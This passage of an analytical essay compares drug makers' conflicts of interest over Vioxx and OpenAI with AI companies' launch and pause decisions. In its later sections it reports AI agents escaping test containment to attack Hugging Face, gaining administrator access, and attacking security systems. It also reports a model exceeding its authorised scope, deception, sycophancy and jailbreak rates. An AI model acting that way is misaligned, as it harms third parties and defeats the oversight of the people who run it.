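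Merck's defence was that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date. Researchers often set such dates in advance so that they cannot choose which events to count. The cut-off could explain why the three heart attacks were missing, but not why data had been deleted. Mayer also said that Merck had presented the later data publicly at an FDA hearing in February 2001, and that the journal's editor had admitted under oath to knowing of them since that August. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that people who did not work for Merck learned of the additional events only six months after publication.

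### Twenty-two months without a warning

Vioxx sales passed $2 billion in 2000, its first full year on the market, and stayed at about $2.5 billion a year until Merck withdrew it. In 2003 they made up roughly 11 per cent of Merck's revenue. Merck gave the VIGOR trial results to the FDA in June 2000, but the warning did not appear on the drug's label until 11 April 2002, according to Senator Charles Grassley in the Senate Finance Committee hearing *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). At $2.5 billion a year, sales over those 22 months came to more than $4 billion.

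The FDA shares the blame for that delay, since it took eight months to put the data before its advisers. But Merck decided what its sales representatives told doctors in the meantime. According to documents that congressional investigators obtained, Merck had its representatives answer doctors' questions with a "Cardiovascular Card", which left out VIGOR and made Vioxx look up to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter, objecting that it was promoting its naproxen explanation without disclosing that this was only a hypothesis.

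David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. If he was right, Merck had less revenue to lose from an earlier warning than it might have feared. But a company can resist a warning because it expects to lose sales, even if the actual loss would be small.

### Two ways of counting deaths

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials gave a cleaner comparison than VIGOR because half the patients took a placebo. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses the lawsuit documents to compare what Merck's statisticians had found in two of the trials with what Merck reported to the FDA.

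| Count of deaths in the two trials | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |
| Kronmal's count of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 |

The internal analysis counted every patient in the group to which the trial had assigned them, whether or not they were still taking the pills. In the figures it gave the FDA for the longer trial, Merck left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, which lowered the Vioxx total by six and left the placebo total unchanged. For the shorter trial, it included deaths up to three months after the trial ended, which added one to the Vioxx total and five to the placebo total. Both choices made Vioxx look safer, although each method has legitimate uses. Counting only patients on treatment, for example,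 can show more clearly the harm a drug does while people are taking it.

METR also had a choice among three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. It published all three scores, whereas Merck did not send its internal analysis to the FDA in 2001.

In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the people overseeing the longer trial knew about the excess deaths. Merck replied that the differences were small and probably "chance fluctuations". Yet in slides for an internal meeting a month earlier, Merck had put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at one in a thousand. The trial had no independent safety board, and Merck had not told the ethics committees at the study sites about the deaths because it did not believe there was a safety issue. The trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients on Vioxx and 12 more on placebo died.

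This is the best evidence that someone at Merck knew more than the company disclosed. Merck's managers may still have believed their own reply. The patients were old, and about half of the excess deaths in the complete data had causes other than heart disease, so the pattern did not point clearly to clotting. Merck said such charges are "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete mortality data, according to American Medical News (2008). Psaty and Kronmal confirm that Merck gave the FDA the full death counts in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

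### The withdrawal

Merck never completed a trial designed to measure the danger to the heart. The evidence came instead from APPROVe, a trial it was running to find out whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps and so reach a new group of patients. APPROVe excluded anyone with a history of heart disease and gave 2,600 people either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo. According to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a critical article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, 3.5 per cent of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 per cent of those on placebo. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the placebo group was taking it.

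Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, told CNN/Money (2004) that an outside investigator had called with the result on 23 September 2004. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later. Merck's shares lost 42 per cent of their value in the following weeks, The Michigan Daily reported, and analysts estimated the legal liabilities at over $12 billion.

Gilmartin probably did not have to withdraw Vioxx, which had $2.5 billion in annual sales. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal, and in February 2005 its advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market with strong warnings. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to the makers of such drugs, and that nine of those ten had voted in favour. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. Gilmartin told the Senate that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal (PBS), which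 strongly suggests that he did not believe it caused heart attacks.

The conduct of Merck's chief executive fits the view that a financial interest has most influence when the evidence is ambiguous. Merck repeatedly interpreted ambiguous results in its own favour, but when a placebo trial left almost no room for interpretation, he acted within a week and at great cost. However, the ambiguity lasted as long as it did partly because Merck had not commissioned a trial that would have resolved it.

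Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Graham testified that his own study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that the excess risk in Merck's trials implied 88,000 to 139,000. Gilmartin called such estimates "just speculation" (CNN/Money). *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a figure of about 100,000 extra heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

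Merck's shares had largely recovered by September 2006, but its legal settlements continued for another decade. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid $950 million in fines and civil settlements. In 2016 it agreed to pay shareholders $830 million. These payments total about $6.6 billion, less than three years of Vioxx sales.

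If each life is valued at $10 million, the middle estimate of 10,000 deaths amounts to a loss of $100 billion, of which Merck paid about 7 per cent. The earlier example of a conflicted decider assumed that the decider would bear a tenth of the loss, so it seems to have overstated the deterrent. This calculation leaves out the benefit to patients whom Vioxx spared a bleeding ulcer. Still, Merck survived selling a product that may have killed thousands of people, so owners of AI companies should not be too sure that a disaster would wipe out the value of their shares.

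### What the company's investigator asked

After the withdrawal, Merck's outside directors hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate the senior managers. His team interviewed 115 people over 20 months, and Merck paid about $21 million for the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Martin found "no basis" for the claim that the managers had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. He did find "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks*. Pharmaceutical Executive observed that, by blaming the sales team, the report absolved Merck's leadership of flagrant wrongdoing.

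Critics of Martin's report pointed to who had paid for it. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the litigation, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers like Martin are "not paid to be impartial". A partner on the investigation acknowledged that nobody had directly asked team members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck (Claims Journal (2006)). But the director who chaired the committee said he had worked with Martin on an earlier investigation that produced unfavourable findings.

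The critics had conflicts of interest too. Krumholz and his three co-authors had worked as consultants for patients suing Merck, and Mayer put the fees for Krumholz and his assistants at roughly $300,000. Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer. Both groups disclosed this work, which also gave them access to the documents. It is safest to rely on the numbers both sides accept, such as the death counts, and to be more sceptical of either side's claims about motives.

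Even if Martin was right, he answered only whether the managers knew. Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest does not require anyone to know that money has swayed them. The experiments on self-serving bias would lead us to expect scientists to sincerely attribute to naproxen a result that threatened their company's best-known drug. The finding of good faith reassured Merck's directors, but it gave future patients less reassurance because managers who err sincerely may do it again.

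### OxyContin

Purdue began selling OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet contains a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and releases it over 12 hours. The FDA-approved label stated that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. Purdue had no clinical study to support the claim. The reasoning was that addicts want a sudden high, which a slow tablet would not provide. But crushing the tablet defeated the slow release, and *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective in Light of the Opioid Epidemic* notes that when OxyContin went on sale it was already known that crushing could extract 68 per cent of the oxycodone.

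Purdue's marketing depended on that sentence, because most doctors used strong opioids sparingly outside cancer care. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, described the campaign in a 2009 article, and *Harmful Marketing* repeats his main figures. Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and its call list from 33,000 to 94,000 doctors. Representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 plus a yearly bonus of $15,000 to $240,000, depending on sales. According to Van Zee, annual sales of OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000.

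Sales representatives on such a bonus talked to doctors about addiction and had a much more direct interest in playing it down than salaried scientists had. Sales and safety work are more separate at AI companies, where the staff who test a model for dangerous abilities don't earn commission on its sales, though many own shares.

Five states required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on special three-part forms and send one copy to a state agency. Purdue's survey research before it launched OxyContin in 1996 found that doctors in these states disliked the forms and worried about government scrutiny, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*. Abby Alpert and colleagues later used the forms as a natural experiment and found that the states with forms received about half as much OxyContin per person as the others in the years after the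 launch. Before the launch, the states with forms had more overdose deaths than the others. This reversed soon afterwards, and death rates in the states with forms grew more slowly for about twenty years.

The five states included California, New York and Texas, which differ from the rest of the country in many ways, but long-standing differences would not explain why the ranking reversed just after OxyContin arrived. Alpert and her co-authors concluded that the drug's introduction and marketing explain a substantial share of American overdose deaths over two decades. Later waves of deaths came mostly from heroin and illegal fentanyl, so part of OxyContin's effect came through people who became addicted to pills and moved on to other drugs.

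### Two guilty pleas and the family's money

In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. It paid about $600 million, and three executives paid $34.5 million. The executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that does not require proof that they knew of the deception, so only the company's plea establishes intent to mislead.

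Purdue went on selling OxyContin and pleaded guilty again in 2020, to federal felonies that included misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration and paying kickbacks to doctors. In April 2026 the judge sentenced the company and ordered it to pay $5.5 billion, but it will not pay most of it because its assets go to its creditors through the bankruptcy.

Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue and sat on its board. After the 2007 plea, they began taking much more money out of the company. According to the US Supreme Court, they withdrew about $11 billion over the following decade, or roughly three-quarters of the company's assets. The family has said that much of it went to taxes. The Sacklers deny wrongdoing, and neither guilty plea covered a member of the family.

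Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2021 a bankruptcy court approved a plan under which the Sackler family would have paid $4.3 billion over nine years and received lifetime protection from lawsuits over opioids. Several states appealed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not block lawsuits against the family by people who had not agreed to give them up. A new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026 (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026). The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion that day and owe another $1.4 billion by May 2029, with the rest due over 15 years. Purdue paid about $900 million. The settlement also bars the family from selling opioids in the United States and requires the release of more than 30 million documents.

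Purdue no longer exists. Its factories belong to Knoa Pharma, a public benefit corporation owned by a non-profit foundation. Knoa can still sell OxyContin. But according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*, a court order forbids Knoa to market its opioids or to use opioid sales in setting anyone's pay.

If Purdue's $900 million counts towards the $7.4 billion, the family will pay about $6.5 billion, or roughly 60 per cent of what it took out. The real cost is lower, because payments spread over 15 years are worth less than the same sum today and the family has had years to invest the money.

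### Owners, managers and what they believed

The Sackler case weakens the argument that owners with most of their wealth in one company will avoid risking its ruin. The Sacklers owned all of Purdue, and OxyContin brought in most of its revenue, so they had as much to fear from its collapse as any founder. But because they controlled the company, they could also take out its cash, and they took most of it after the first guilty plea had shown them the danger. When the company failed, much of their fortune was elsewhere. Anthropic's founders could also move wealth out of their company by selling shares once their lock-up ends, though the founders of a listed company cannot empty its accounts for themselves.

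Merck's shares belonged to thousands of investors, and its managers could not take out its assets. Merck still interpreted the evidence on Vioxx favourably for years, but its ownership may help to explain why it eventually gave up the drug while Purdue kept selling OxyContin. Merck also had many other drugs and a reputation to protect, so giving up Vioxx was painful but possible for Gilmartin. Purdue would have had little left to sell without OxyContin. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from that of relying on one product, and their drugs differed as well.

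The companies also differed in what their people knew. Merck had a result with two possible explanations, and the evidence to decide between them came in slowly. Purdue had no clinical study to support its claim about abuse, and it kept making similar claims as reports of abuse spread from about 2000. A rule that punished only lying would eventually have caught Purdue but missed most of what went wrong at Merck. The contrast isn't perfect, because Purdue's early managers may have believed the theory about slow release, and someone at Merck had seen the slides that put the probability of chance at one in a thousand.

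### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A borderline decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold is much closer to VIGOR than to OxyContin's label. Merck had 24 heart attacks to interpret, and Anthropic had results from six pairs of biologists. Both companies had a plausible reason to discount the worrying result. Merck said that naproxen protects the heart, and Anthropic said that models do worse in real work than on tests. Outsiders could check Merck's reason by calculating how protective naproxen would have to be to explain the result, and in 2002 researchers reported that naproxen did not affect the risk of a heart attack. Anthropic gave no figure for its reason that outsiders could check.

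AI companies have more revenue at stake in a single type of product than Merck did. Vioxx brought in about a ninth of Merck's sales, whereas Anthropic sells little besides its models, which makes it closer to Purdue. However, an AI company that withdraws one model can still sell its older ones, so a single launch may be more comparable to Vioxx.

Harm from drugs is easier to measure than harm from AI models. Heart attacks are common enough that a trial with a few thousand patients can show that a drug causes more of them. The misuse that AI thresholds describe is rare or has never happened, so a developer must predict it from tests of what a model can do. Anthropic could sell a dangerous model for a year without an attack and learn almost nothing about whether it had been right to clear the model. The first clear evidence that it was wrong might be a catastrophic attack.

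Merck sold the same molecule for more than five years, long enough for the APPROVe trial to finish and for researchers to study patients' records. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old. By the time anyone had gathered evidence about one model, the company would be selling another, and it could say with some truth that the old findings no longer applied.

Vioxx endangered the people who took it, and once the risk was on the label, they or their doctors could at least weigh it against the pain relief. People who might die in an attack planned with a chatbot's help have bought nothing and will never see a label, so they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the product. They also lack the protection patients usually get from a drug company's fear of losing their trust.

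The FDA had decades of experience, a legal right to the trial results and the power to refuse Merck approval to sell Vioxx. It still took 22 months to change the label, and Merck's favourable interpretation of the results stood in the meantime. Graham's superiors called him a maverick on the eve of his testimony. AI developers in the United States need no such approval before they sell a model, and the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, dates only from 2024. An AI company's favourable interpretation could therefore easily stand for longer than Merck's did.

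## Do the recorded AI launch and pause decisions show the bias?

Patients' lawsuits made public the Merck slides and emails that showed how the company had interpreted its own trials. The public record on AI companies is thinner, consisting of leaks to newspapers, lawsuits that no court has yet decided, and the companies' own posts. Still, ten decisions since 2024 about launching, testing, pausing or postponing are documented well enough to examine.

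A decision is evidence of bias if there is a record of commercial pressure on it, it went against the advice of the company's safety staff, and a disinterested person with the same information would have decided differently. The third condition is the hardest to establish. It also matters most, because a company can hurry a launch against its safety staff's advice and still be right to go ahead.

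The recorded decisions are also a poor sample of companies' decisions. Unhappy employees leak bad decisions and lawyers sue over them, while press offices publicise good ones. Suppose an unbiased company released too early five times and waited too long five times. Former staff would complain about the early releases, but hardly anyone would hear about the needless delays. A short list of bad launches would therefore look much the same whether or not the company leaned towards releasing.

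### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that could also listen and speak, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed source said. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, according to an analysis finished after the launch.

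Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, announced his resignation within two days of the launch. On 17 May he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and from then on had a competing interest. OpenAI told the Post that it had cut no corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

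The pressure from a rival is better documented here than in most of the other cases, but OpenAI's rules probably allowed the release anyway. Under the framework in force at the time, OpenAI's leadership could release a model rated medium risk or lower. OpenAI's August system card rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin, and low for everything else. Rivalry seems to have shortened the tests to a week, but a month of testing would probably have led to the same decision. A week of testing could have missed something serious in a more dangerous model.

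### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained on 2 May that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, without naming who had made it.

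Staff warned OpenAI about the update, but the company released it anyway, relying on a measure of user approval, which is close to what it sells. But the testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, the numbers were good, and OpenAI could reverse the update within days. A manager with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, the test scores were alarming but the staff's impressions were reassuring, and the company relied most on the staff. Two decisions at two companies prove little, but if one company always relied on whichever kind of evidence favoured release, that would be good evidence of bias.

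OpenAI did not determine whether the update crossed a risk threshold, because its framework did not cover flattery. The commercial interest in an agreeable chatbot has since become a legal problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued the company, claiming among other things that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued Altman personally and accused him of ignoring internal safety warnings. The attorney general's public statement did not connect the accusation to any particular launch.

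### Anthropic's narrower security standard

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included a security standard against theft of the model. Eight days earlier Anthropic had narrowed that standard to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning roughly staff who have or can request lasting access to the systems that process the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, drew attention to the timing and to how many employees the exception might cover.

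Amodei and Kaplan jointly had the final say on whether a model had reached a threshold, and the board approved changes to the policy. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $3 billion. If a new model brings in a fifth of revenue, as in the earlier example, delaying Opus 4 by a month would have cost about $50 million. Google and OpenAI also launched products the same month as Opus 4.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for the change. Stopping a trusted insider is very hard, and a company is most likely to find out which parts of a standard it can't meet when it first prepares to apply the standard. Anthropic also listed the change in its public log. A disinterested person might have accepted the same security, but could have kept the old text and admitted that the company fell short of it. Anthropic could release the model on time and say that it complied because it had rewritten the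 standard.

Anthropic was cautious in deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, since it switched on the safeguards without being sure. If its interests had any influence, it was on what the safeguards had to achieve.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

OpenAI had a similar dispute over its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It released the model on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires. A California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, so a breach would also be illegal (Fortune, 2026).

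The missing safeguards concerned models that act against their developer's wishes. OpenAI said it needed them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied.

OpenAI interpreted its own clause after it had a finished model to sell, and it chose the interpretation that allowed the launch. It may have intended that interpretation when it wrote the framework, and it was careful to treat the model as High in the first place. An outside body would have had no launch date to meet, but nobody knows which interpretation it would have chosen.

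### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that can use software without supervision, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

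OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had been monitoring the work it thought most dangerous, such as its largest training runs, but not every test in which models used tools. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This is among the clearest signs in the record that a company went without a precaution its experts wanted.

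The precaution was also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Leaving it out therefore saved money and left more computing power for research, though nobody has published evidence that this was the reason. OpenAI may just have ranked this risk too low.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over this attack and other incidents. He blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more often than it had told the public. The complaint also describes agents that got into software databases and foreign government systems, and some that gained administrator-level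 access to OpenAI's own infrastructure (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

Bonta accuses OpenAI of continuing to test more powerful models when it had reason to know its containment was unreliable. He also says it misled the public about its safeguards, stonewalled his investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up. His legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

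California wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. California courts can count violations in other ways, such as one for each person misled, which would produce a far larger sum. The claim on profits is more relevant to conflicts of interest, because a court would have to work out what OpenAI gained by testing as it did.

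OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have said their systems broke into places they should not have. But if competition makes companies test too fast, it would affect all of them, so accidents at rivals do not rebut Bonta's charge about growth.

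Bonta is an elected official who may gain votes by suing a powerful company, but he also had a reason not to sue. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

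No court has ruled on these claims. The press accounts of the complaint mention no email or memo that connects the weak monitoring to a launch date or a sales target. If such documents exist, the lawsuit may make them public, as the Vioxx lawsuits did with Merck's internal documents. For now, Bonta has a stronger case that OpenAI's testing was unsafe than that the pursuit of growth made it unsafe.

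### Declaring Astra Critical

OpenAI made its most prominent finding against its own commercial interest less than three weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it definitively classified Astra's cyber abilities as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed a model at that level in any category.

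By then the evidence left little doubt. Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system. It also scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, and in a newer version of that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A decision-maker with a conflict of interest would have reached the same conclusion as one without, so the September finding is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles uncertain cases. The August warning is better evidence, because OpenAI acted before it was sure.

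In the same September post that declared the threshold crossed, OpenAI also made the more difficult judgement that its safeguards were good enough. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. If OpenAI's sales run at twice last year's $20 billion and Astra brings in a fifth of them, a 27-day delay cost about $600 million at most, and less if OpenAI had not been ready to launch in early August.

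OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten jailbreaks against Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and account checks, so the real chance should be much lower, but a company has to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

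In OpenAI's tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol did so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested independently whether models would launch unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that here Astra was more likely to attack than Sol. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

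The two tests measured different things, and the institute's attacks were simulations. The institute did not argue that OpenAI should have kept Astra off the market. But OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best followed its instructions, and the institute, which had nothing to sell, found a setting in which Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. The evidence on drug trials gives reason to expect this kind of difference between a company's tests and an outsider's, even when both are honest.

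OpenAI's framework gave the final decision on Astra to Altman or someone he chose, but OpenAI has not said who made it. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, which may explain part of its caution. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Critical label also signalled to customers that Astra was extremely capable, and because the safeguards mainly restricted its cyber abilities, OpenAI could still sell its other abilities.

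### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them, for models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. TheWrap reported that Brockman said in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

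A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run that should have been offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. This alarm may not have had top priority. If it did, the company broke its own rule within weeks of introducing it, probably without any chief executive deciding to do so. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

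These pauses hurt the companies, and companies that cared only about speed would have tried to avoid them. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. California alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. If so, continuing the work would have put the company's models and data at risk. OpenAI also faced legal pressure because 15 states demanded answers about the hack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

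Regulation is a weaker explanation for the August pause. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. California's subpoena came after the pause, in September according to the Los Angeles Times or October according to International Business Times UK.

Anthropic also stopped some work. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its stock-market filing became public in October. A company about to sell $81 billion of shares may have a reason to hurry, but it also has a strong reason to avoid another break-in while investors are reading its prospectus. The coming listing could therefore explain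 the pause as easily as a failure to pause.

None of these pauses depended on a threshold determination, though the extra rules for Astra did. The companies paused because they could see that their models had misbehaved or their containment had failed.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also did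 worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

OpenAI gave up a launch that its customers were expecting, a decision consistent with its safety head's public statement. Nobody has reported who made the decision. The case counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins at OpenAI. The Journal called it one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry down.

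But OpenAI's choice was easier than a decision about a borderline threshold. It could compare the new model directly with the old one, and the new one was worse at following instructions and reporting its work accurately. Paying customers would notice these faults, which were also dangerous. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, so OpenAI gave up an improvement but not all its income from the model. It also had to consider its reputation, since it had halted some of its most advanced training only days earlier.

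Jain attributed part of the problem to a trade-off. OpenAI had been trying to stop models from being "lazy", or giving up when a task gets hard, but a more persistent model is also more likely to exceed what the user allowed. Customers want persistence, so commercial pressure could have contributed to the fault by shaping the training goals, long before anyone had to decide whether to release the model.

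### The postponed listing

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety", and that he was happy to wait while the company did the necessary work. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that the New York Times had reported on 25 June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. A main consideration was that SpaceX's shares had risen after its $85 billion listing and then quickly fallen. The war in Iran had also unsettled markets.

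Safety concerns may have led OpenAI to delay its stock market listing, which was still undecided in June, but it would probably have waited anyway. The delay did it little harm, because private investors went on to value it at $1.25 trillion in November. It also put off the disclosures about Altman's investments that Republican attorneys general had asked for. This case has the least to do with threshold determinations, because a listing is not a decision about any model. It matters mainly because OpenAI can make its next few safety decisions without a daily share price.

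### Promises to put safety first

Altman has also said he would accept a falling share price once OpenAI goes public. When Vanity Fair, whose publisher has a content deal with OpenAI, asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." According to Dina, he said that the mission would take priority over returns in any conflict, that a non-profit would still govern the company, and that OpenAI was ready to grow more slowly than it could. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

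Amodei's statement on the day Anthropic listed, which Hindustan Times published, was at least as strong. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. He added that the hardest safety work was still to come and that the company would have to direct more of its talent towards it.

Both promises are public, which makes them harder to break, but neither man has yet had to keep his at the expense of a listed company's share price. Anthropic has been listed for only days, and in February it dropped its written commitment to pause. Amodei's promise is also more limited than it sounds, because Anthropic said in its prospectus that it would not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry did. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic delays its own models when they are unsafe but doesn't hold them back just because the whole field is moving too fast.

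Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also argued that releasing AI widely helps make it safer. They compare it to cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. If they are right, releasing a model usually also protects the public. The argument has some force for defensive uses, such as finding and repairing software flaws. But it is also a convenient belief for someone who has to earn back the cost of a model, and an executive who sincerely held it would see little conflict of interest to guard against.

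### The cases side by side

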